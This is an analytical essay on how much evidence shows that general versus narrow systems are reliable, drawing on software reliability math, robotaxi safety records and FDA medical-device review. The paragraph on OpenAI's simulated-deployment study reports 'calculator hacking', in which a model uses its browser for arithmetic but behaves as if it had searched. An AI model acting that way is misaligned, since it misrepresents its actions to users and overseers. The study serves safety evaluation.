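If a system runs several versions of a program and lets them vote, testers still have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard. They could skip this measurement if the failures were independent. Three versions that each fail once in a million inputs would then have two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently, because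 different programmers make similar mistakes on hard inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be that a program will keep running without failure. Suppose the observer has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failure and knows nothing else about it. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of another billion hours, the program must first run for a billion hours without failure.

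Confidence in the developer could fill some of the gap, but Littlewood and Strigini think track records support only modest claims. If a company's method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, they put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

Airlines nevertheless use software in critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the drafters of the certification guidance for airliners considered setting a numerical failure rate for software, but found no method that could show it with enough confidence. The guidance instead covers how developers should design, check and document the software, and the regulator accepted evidence of this work in place of the missing test evidence. Under British nuclear guidance, by contrast, engineers were never to assume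 that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well.

The flight example also shows that the testing needed depends on how rare failures must be, not only on the range of tasks. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 on each of 1,000 tasks takes 299,000 trials, while showing a rate below one failure per billion hours on a single task takes about 3 billion hours. Kalra and Paddock used the same arithmetic to calculate that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles. A general assistant that answers harmless questions may need less testing than a narrow program that can crash an aircraft.

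### Evidence from millions of users

These calculations leave out the advantage that a very large number of people use the same general system. A hundred million copies in constant use would accumulate Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in 100 hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that widespread use can demonstrate very high reliability, and they give the US telephone network as an example. Its switches ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

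If ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users each asked one question a week, 2,995 questions would arrive every six seconds. Even a topic that made up one question in a million would come up 300 times a week and reach 2,995 in ten weeks. A company whose product covers only that topic might take years to collect as many cases.

All of ChatGPT's users rely on the same few models, so when one user finds a fault, the developer can repair it for everyone. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, such as reading a table or following instructions, so success on 99 tasks is some evidence about the hundredth. The figure of 299,500 trials is too high because it treats every task as if the tester had learned nothing from the others. Separate narrow programs share much less, so each needs its own track record.

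However, using a system produces evidence only if someone checks the results. A person who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out, or may find out too late to report it. The evidence also comes after release, when failures have already harmed users. Pooled evidence is therefore a reason to release a general system early, but it cannot be used to verify the system before release.

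The evidence also goes out of date. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers have no good way to measure how similar a new program is to an old one. AI developers replace the whole model every few months, so they need to know how much of the old model's record still applies to the new one.

In OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5 deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed the last reply from real conversations with an older model and had the new model write another. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those after release.

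The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can reduce.

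This is good evidence that a developer can apply what it learns from one version to the next, at least for common failures. But a simulation of a million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a rare disaster that happens once in 10 million. The data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so a hospital that wants the model to read patient records would learn little from the results.

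### Predicting results on untested tasks

The pooled-evidence argument depends on whether success on some tasks predicts success on others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They scored 16,108 questions on 18 scales, each measuring how much a question demands of an ability such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They gave the questions to 15 language models and trained a program to predict from the scores which questions each model would get right.

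The score for the predictions is the probability that the program gave the model a higher chance of success on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on questions from new benchmarks (standard test sets). Its predictions were better than guessing in all three cases, but they got worse as the questions became less familiar.

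Predictions of this kind are more useful for modest reliability standards than for strict ones. On new tasks, the predicted success rates differed from the actual ones by about two percentage points on average. That error hardly matters to a buyer who wants 90% accuracy, but it is twenty times the permitted failure rate for a buyer who wants no more than one failure in 1,000.

Tasks with the same name can also differ greatly in difficulty. One model in the study scored 90.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 13.3% on a harder set, although the creators of both sets described them as tests of mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Scores* (2026) also found that detailed ability profiles predict answers to unseen mathematics questions better than simpler methods do, including across benchmarks. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance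 varied widely even between tasks drawn from the same dataset. How well a model predicted the other columns of a table was a poor guide to how well it predicted the column of interest.

Averages over many models are easier to predict than the behaviour of one. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used results in some languages to predict mathematics scores in another. It predicted a language's average difficulty to within about 3 percentage points and a particular model's score to within about 6. But Apertus-70B scored 23% in English when the method predicted 75%. A buyer deploys a particular model, and an error that large would be enough to ruin the product.

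Predictions are also least certain for the hardest work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses 19,535 test questions to judge which jobs suit an AI system. None of the questions reaches the top level of difficulty on any of the paper's scales, and only a small share reach the level below. An employer who wants to give a system the firm's most demanding work would have to extrapolate beyond the test.

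## Driverless cars: permission to drive in some places before others

Driving conditions vary so much that skill in one place may not carry over to another. A car that handles a wide, dry street in suburban Phoenix may fail on a snowy road in Denver or a roundabout in London. Developers and regulators therefore limit a driverless car to an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive itself. Within driving, a car approved for certain streets is the narrow system and a car meant to drive anywhere is the general one.

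SAE International, an engineering society, distinguishes "high automation" from "full automation" in its levels of driving automation. A car with high automation drives itself in certain conditions without ever needing a person to take over, while one with full automation can drive itself wherever a human can drive. The robotaxis (driverless taxis) on US streets have high automation.

A company can extend each part of an operating domain separately. In Dallas, the robotaxi company Waymo had carried passengers on city streets for about five months before it was ready to test driverless cars on the freeways. Waymo calls that test the last step before it carries passengers on them.

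### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

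That is the least demanding case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To show that a fleet with some deaths is safer than human drivers, a tester has to separate a real difference from luck. If *h* is the human death rate per mile and *r* is the fleet's true rate, the miles needed for 95% confidence are

*n* = *r* × (1.645 / (*h* − *r*))²

For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, this gives about 5 billion miles, and the fleet would still have only a 50% chance of passing the test. For an 80% chance, 1.645 becomes 2.487 and the distance rises to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so smaller improvements take far more miles to show. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

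Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

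No developer could drive billions of miles before release. Google's 55 test cars, the best-known fleet at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Human drivers also get safer over time, partly because cars improve, so a test that lasted decades would end with an outdated standard, such as the 1994 US rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A company can collect enough miles only by putting its cars into service, but the miles were meant to justify that decision. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot schemes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

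These figures compare cars that can drive anywhere with all US driving. Limiting a car to a smaller operating domain can increase the miles needed. If deaths per mile are half as common on a city's slow streets, a car needs twice as many death-free miles, 550 million, to show that it matches human drivers there. A small domain still helps because the developer can leave out conditions that the car handles badly, map every street, and gather all the car's miles in one place.

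In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the study ignores similar arguments about aerospace, published more than 20 years earlier by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Phil Koopman, another safety engineer, calls the study dated in the same exchange, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. One clear limit is that the calculations assume the car doesn't change, while developers keep updating its software.

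### Waymo's record in its first cities

Google's project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In December 2018 Waymo began a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. Many of the cars still had a safety driver. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. By early 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police.

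Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. It expanded to Los Angeles in 2024 and to Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas followed two weeks later. In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to five existing service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

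Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in its five longest-running areas by the end of June 2026:

| Area | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million |

The June edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would still need more than 50 years to reach Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion.

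Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

The company does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate for human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's study, there would have been about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison.

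Waymo produces these figures itself, but the crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It also publishes the data so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The comparison depends partly on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

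The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. They exclude freeways and include no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those streets, but it can't show how safe they would be on an unmapped mountain road.

The crash record also came too late to justify the first release. Before it deploys a new version, Waymo prepares a safety case, which uses test results to argue that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In one study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from the Phoenix suburb of Chandler in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is available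 before release, but its reliability depends on how realistic the simulation is. Waymo also sets its own criteria for what counts as safe enough.

### Whether evidence carried over to new cities

If evidence from one city is useful in the next, a company should need less time to open its service in each new city. One measure of that time is how long Waymo limited the service in each city to selected riders before letting anyone use it.

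| City | First riders from the public | Open to anyone | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | August 2023 (paid rides) | June 2024 | 10 months |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 | Over 5 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 | About 6 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 6 weeks |

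Waymo also moved quickly through the earlier stages in its newest cities. On July 8, 2026, it announced that it would soon remove the safety drivers in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with employees as the first passengers. By mid-September, members of the public were riding in all four cities.

This is what one would expect if evidence carried over, but other things could also shorten the wait, such as a company having more cars. San Antonio's service opened earlier in the year than those in San Diego and Tampa, but all three became open to anyone on the same day, so San Antonio waited longest, according to the October edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

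Crash rates are better evidence of whether the cars' abilities carry over from one city to another. In the five areas with published figures, human drivers have between 1.95 and 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's cars have between 0.52 and 0.86. The cars' rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, which suggests that they can do most of what they do in Phoenix in Atlanta too.

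A new city's own record, though, provides little evidence about the most serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of the same result. A conclusion that the cars prevent serious injuries in Atlanta would therefore rest largely on data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

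Waymo's pooled safety record has improved slightly as its fleet has grown. The company reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million and 95% fewer at 271 million. However, each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent decline in safety might barely show.

Evidence carries over less well when the conditions change. Denver has snowy winters, and Waymo opened there before its published comparison included snow. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas were also the first cities where most of Waymo's cars were a new van, the Ojai. Most of the 271 million miles therefore come from a different vehicle. Waymo opened in Denver on the same day as in San Diego and Tampa, but Denver was not among the cities it opened to everyone on October 14. The weather may be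 a reason, though a shortage of cars would explain it equally well.

Regulators also affect how quickly Waymo can expand. In California, it needs permission for each area. It received permission for San Diego in mid-August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*) and opened its service to the public there about two weeks later.

Permission can take much longer in London. Waymo had planned to start a commercial service there in September 2026, but by late August it had none of the three approvals it needed. One agency must list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in London's operating domain. Another must issue a passenger permit, and the city's transport authority, Transport for London, must consent. In July, its director of strategy said of publishing guidelines, "I do not think we are in a rush." Waymo could offer the same record from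 US streets in both countries, but British authorities could refuse to let it start. They also had reason to want more evidence, since Londoners drive on the left and the published comparison covers only American cities.

### Tesla with and without a driver

Tesla, by contrast, lets its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steer, brake and change lanes on almost any road, while a human driver watches and must be ready to take over. In effect, the driver does output verification, checking the car's actions as they happen. Tesla can therefore sell the system for use in places where it has never shown that the car is safe by itself, and the driver must do much of the work of preventing errors.

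Tesla's FSD software had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, and was available in nine EU countries, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent News report on Tesla's results (苏, 2026).

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller. A US regulatory document put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). In September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car it designed for driverless use. In November, Austin was still the only city where Cybercabs ran without a human supervisor (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). In Philadelphia, where Tesla has no licence for driverless operation, a person supervises the car.

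This comparison supports the view that breadth delays deployment, because both services come from the same company and share much of their technology. Tesla offers the system almost everywhere when a person is checking it, but limits the driverless service to selected areas. The driverless service in Austin also stopped at 11 p.m. at first, though Tesla later began offering rides around the clock.

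Tesla's robotaxis have driven too little to show much about their safety. In July, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable incidents" included every injury, a fleet with the average US injury rate would have about a 75% chance of no injuries over that distance. By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million miles, still about half of the 3.9 million injury-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's table.

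NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, four involving driverless cars and four involving cars with a human supervisor. Most were minor, such as hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour, but one crash in Austin led to hospital treatment for an injury listed as minor. Loynds cites more than 40 incidents across all Tesla robotaxis. These counts can't be compared directly with Waymo's, because companies have to report even slight contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

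Loynds notes that every takeover by a remote operator in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. But companies file these reports only after crashes, so a takeover that prevented one would not appear.

Supervised driving has a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, from January to September 2026. Crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere from a year earlier, both much faster than subscriptions. However, the average subscriber may have driven more miles with the software on, and a larger share of those miles were in cities, where driving is harder. Tesla says that drivers using the system have about nine times fewer major collisions than drivers without it. Both sets of figures measure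 a car and a driver together, so they can't show how the car would do alone.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA mostly asks questions after release. It sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards. The answers were due on October 30, almost two months after the service began. NHTSA was also reviewing a petition about alleged speeding by the robotaxis in school zones.

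### Uber, Cruise and whether safety paid

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that careful driverless car companies did better commercially, comparing Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber. Waymo had the strongest safety record and led the market, while Uber and Cruise took more risks and left it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause this outcome, and the claim can be tested against the failures of Uber and Cruise.

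On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to catch such errors, was watching a video on a phone.

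Both forms of verification failed. Uber's testing had missed an ordinary situation within its operating domain, and the person checking the car's actions had stopped paying attention. Defining a domain only by streets, speeds and weather does not identify every situation a car could meet there.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash, and the company did not return to public roads until December. Investors still put $1 billion into the driverless unit in April 2019, valuing it at $7.25 billion. Uber gave the unit up to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020. The crash had delayed Uber's work and damaged trust in the company, but Uber also had strong financial reasons to leave, because the pandemic had cut demand for rides and the company was shedding unprofitable businesses.

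The case of Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), supports the claim better. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

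California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, calling the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Waymo, which had received the same permission in the same city, kept its permits and continued to expand. Cruise's suspension followed a safety failure, but the way the company dealt with the regulator also contributed, so the case shows the value of candour as well as safe driving.

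GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had made both problems worse, but GM's reluctance to spend more may also have contributed to the decision. Alphabet, by contrast, had committed another $5 billion to Waymo in July 2024.

Funding could explain both safety and success. A company with a patient, wealthy owner can afford to test for longer, expand to new cities slowly and survive years of losses. Argo AI, a driverless car developer, had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Experience may matter too, since Google started its project in 2009, well before Uber or Cruise began competing with it.

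Four companies are also too few to establish a pattern. Even if safety had no effect on success, the safest of the four would lead the market by chance one time in four. Narayanan and Kapoor also chose and described the companies after two of them had failed, which makes it easier to see the companies' safety practices as the cause.

Tesla's outcome is still uncertain. Its supervised system is gaining subscribers while reported crashes rise, and its robotaxi service is growing while NHTSA asks how the company certified the Cybercab. If Tesla overtakes Waymo with a worse crash rate, the link between safety and success will look much weaker, but if regulators restrict Tesla first, its case will resemble Cruise's.

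## Medical devices: approval for one use at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device against its intended use, which limits the device much as an operating domain limits a robotaxi. The maker states what the device does, which patients it is for and who will operate it, and submits evidence for that use. To claim a new use, the maker usually has to submit new evidence.

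The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI software takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route and then serve as a predicate for others. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

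A narrow program fits this process well. If its purpose is to find fluid around the lung on adult chest X-rays, the FDA can judge how much harm a mistake would do and whether a predicate exists. A system that answers any medical question has no close predicate, and the harm from a mistake depends on the question.

FDA staff described this problem in a paper for the agency's digital health advisory committee, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Generative AI, which produces new text or images, can take on varied and unfamiliar tasks, so the limits of a device's output are uncertain. If the intended purpose isn't well defined, the agency may find it hard to classify the device or work out which requirements apply, even before testing begins.

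### Counting devices that use general models

The FDA last updated its public list of authorised AI devices on September 4, 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). The list had 1,614 devices that month, up from 1,451 a year earlier, as The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports. About three quarters are for radiology.

It is harder to find out how many of these devices use foundation models or language models. In a July 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA left identifying devices with language models to a future update and encouraged manufacturers to mention such models in their public summaries.

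Outside counts suggest that very few authorised devices use language models or other generative AI. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found none that involved a language model, though more than 100 used AI to generate data. The Medical Futurist says there were still no authorised devices with generative AI in September 2026, but that can't be right, because the FDA had cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model, nine months earlier. At least two cleared products, from Aidoc and DeepHealth, also run on foundation models.

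### A language model around a fixed insulin plan

The opinion article *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) argues that the FDA's usual framework won't work for generative AI because the framework requires proof for very specific clinical purposes. UpDoc's clearance suggests the framework can work if the maker restricts what the model does.

UpDoc keeps in touch with patients between doctor's visits and helps them adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281). A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm applies the doctor's insulin plan. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this algorithm as a deterministic protocol, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

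This makes the algorithm easier to test. Suppose the doctor wants the patient to add two units of insulin if three morning glucose readings average more than 130, take four units fewer if any reading is below 70, and otherwise keep the same dose. However patients describe their readings, the algorithm uses only three numbers. If each reading is a whole number from 40 to 400, there are about 47 million possible combinations. A computer can test all of them in minutes, and one test of each is enough because the algorithm always gives the same answer for the same readings.

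The language model still needs statistical testing, but the main question is now whether it passes on the right numbers. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will apply the plan correctly to the wrong reading. A tester can count such mistakes. By the failure-free rule, 2,995 independent conversations without one would show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The tester must also check that the model doesn't offer dosing advice of its own and that it recognizes when a patient describes symptoms of dangerously low blood sugar.

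This design has a trust cost because the product loses most of what a language model can do. It can't change the plan for a patient whose situation the doctor didn't foresee, even if the model could suggest something sensible.

Aidoc restricts a general model in a different way. In 2026 the FDA cleared a triage product that runs on the company's foundation model. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, includes this clearance among the landmark authorisations in its review of the FDA's list. Triage software flags scans that may show something urgent, so a radiologist reads them sooner. The radiologist still reads the other scans, so if the software misses a finding, the main harm to the patient is delay, provided the radiologist stays as careful as before.

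Aidoc had clearance for flags but not for First Read, which drafts reports. A draft report can invent or omit almost any finding, whereas a flag is either right or wrong. UpDoc accepts open-ended speech and Aidoc's model has broad training, but both cleared products can produce only a few kinds of output. The FDA has been willing to clear general models for medical use when their makers keep the output narrow.

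### Narrow tools with weak evidence

A narrow purpose makes good testing possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Epic's sepsis predictor had one task, to warn hospital staff that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used it inside Epic's records software without FDA clearance.

In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the tool's warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool gave warnings in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate about eight warnings to find one case. It missed the other 1,709 cases. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the tool scored 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

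Because the tool had only one task, one hospital system could measure its errors from records it already held. Nobody had to measure them before hospitals began to rely on the warnings. The failure happened partly because no outside body had asked to see the evidence first.

FDA review can also leave a device's effect on patients untested. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for published research on every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

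Companies submit test results to the FDA that they never publish as trials, so the other devices may still have evidence behind them, but those results mostly concern accuracy. A program can find collapsed lungs reliably without improving patients' survival, for example if doctors would have found them in time anyway. Lunde partly blames the use of predicates, which lets a new device rely on its similarity to an old one. If the FDA demanded proof of better outcomes from general systems, it would be asking for something that very few narrow devices have provided.

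### Testing a device as medicine tests a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper that asks the public 26 questions and sets no policy. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas in it.

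Nobody can test a device on every input if users can type whatever they like, so the FDA asks whether it could assess generative AI in much the same way as doctors, through what it calls a competency-based approach. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills rather than every case the doctor might meet, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. Under a similar approach for AI, makers would have to test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the foundation model.

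The amount of evidence would depend on the risk, which the FDA proposes to place on a grid with two axes. One is how independently the software acts. It may give information without recommending anything, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces several of the agency's examples:

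| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A narrow product can rank high on this grid, as the insulin example shows. The agency would also consider more than a product's wording, so advice to go to hospital would count as directing the user even if the software adds "talk to your doctor". The risk may be higher when the user is a patient who can't check the answer. The agency would also count sending everyone to hospital as a harm.

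General assistants are difficult to place in a single category because the same conversation might begin with poison ivy and end with chest pain. The FDA says it would consider how realistic conversations develop. The maker would then need evidence about the most dangerous advice users are likely to get, or evidence that the assistant reliably declines to give it.

The paper lists ten elements for tests outside the clinic, which the FDA calls benchmarking. A maker would use the ones that suit its product's purpose and risk.

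| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | False reassurance, or too much alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence, or failure to defer to a clinician |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
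| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Working with numbers | Correct doses and units, and attention to implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear, kind language that puts no pressure on the patient |
| Generality | Consistency | Similar advice across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
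| Generality | Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agents | Safe action | Noticing tool errors, and asking a person before an irreversible step |

Because none of the ten elements is a disease, the approach doesn't require a separate test for every condition. If a maker had to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on each element, it would need about 30,000 failure-free cases in total, whether users asked about 50 diseases or 5,000. But a product could pass the overall test of medical knowledge and still give bad advice about a rare disease.

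The comparison with doctors is weakest here. An examiner can infer a lot from a doctor's answers because doctors go through similar long training, and a doctor who can manage a hard case can usually manage an easy one. Language models' abilities are less even, and Zhou and colleagues found the models' results harder to predict on unfamiliar questions. A device could also pass a public benchmark because its model had seen the questions in training, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

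Marking thousands of free-text answers takes experts a lot of time. The FDA would want the markers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and says the same would apply to a language model used as a marker. Single AI judges have approved many wrong answers in other tests, so independence alone isn't enough. Innolitics suggests that human experts check a sample of the AI judge's marks.

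### From stored records to patients

Benchmarks may not predict how a device will perform in a clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm the results there. They become more rigorous, and generally expose patients to more risk, as the list goes on:

1. The maker runs the device on stored data from real patients.
2. The device runs alongside normal care, but its outputs stay hidden from those who treat the patients.
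3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't suggest a prospective trial for every device. Where no single answer is correct, the agency raises the possibility of comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. The choice matters because a device slightly better than the median clinician may still fall well short of what a panel would advise.

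The agency also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks from time to time, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared and has argued for this since 2024, says that a study before release tests only one version of a device in one group of patients, and that it can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything.

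Suppose a device makes a serious error in 1 of every 2,000 cases. Clinicians who check 6,000 outputs have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. If they do this on stored cases before release, no patient is affected. If the company instead releases the device first, and clinicians review 1% of the 100,000 cases it handles each month, they need six months to check 6,000 outputs. By then, about 300 patients have received a seriously wrong result.

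The later checks do have the advantage of covering real patients in the hospitals that use the device. Regular checks would probably have quickly exposed the flaws in Epic's sepsis tool that Epic's own validation did not reveal. The right balance between earlier and later checks depends on how much harm errors would cause. Three hundred bad suggestions about poison ivy may be acceptable in exchange for earlier access and better evidence, but 300 wrong decisions about clot-dissolving drugs would not be.

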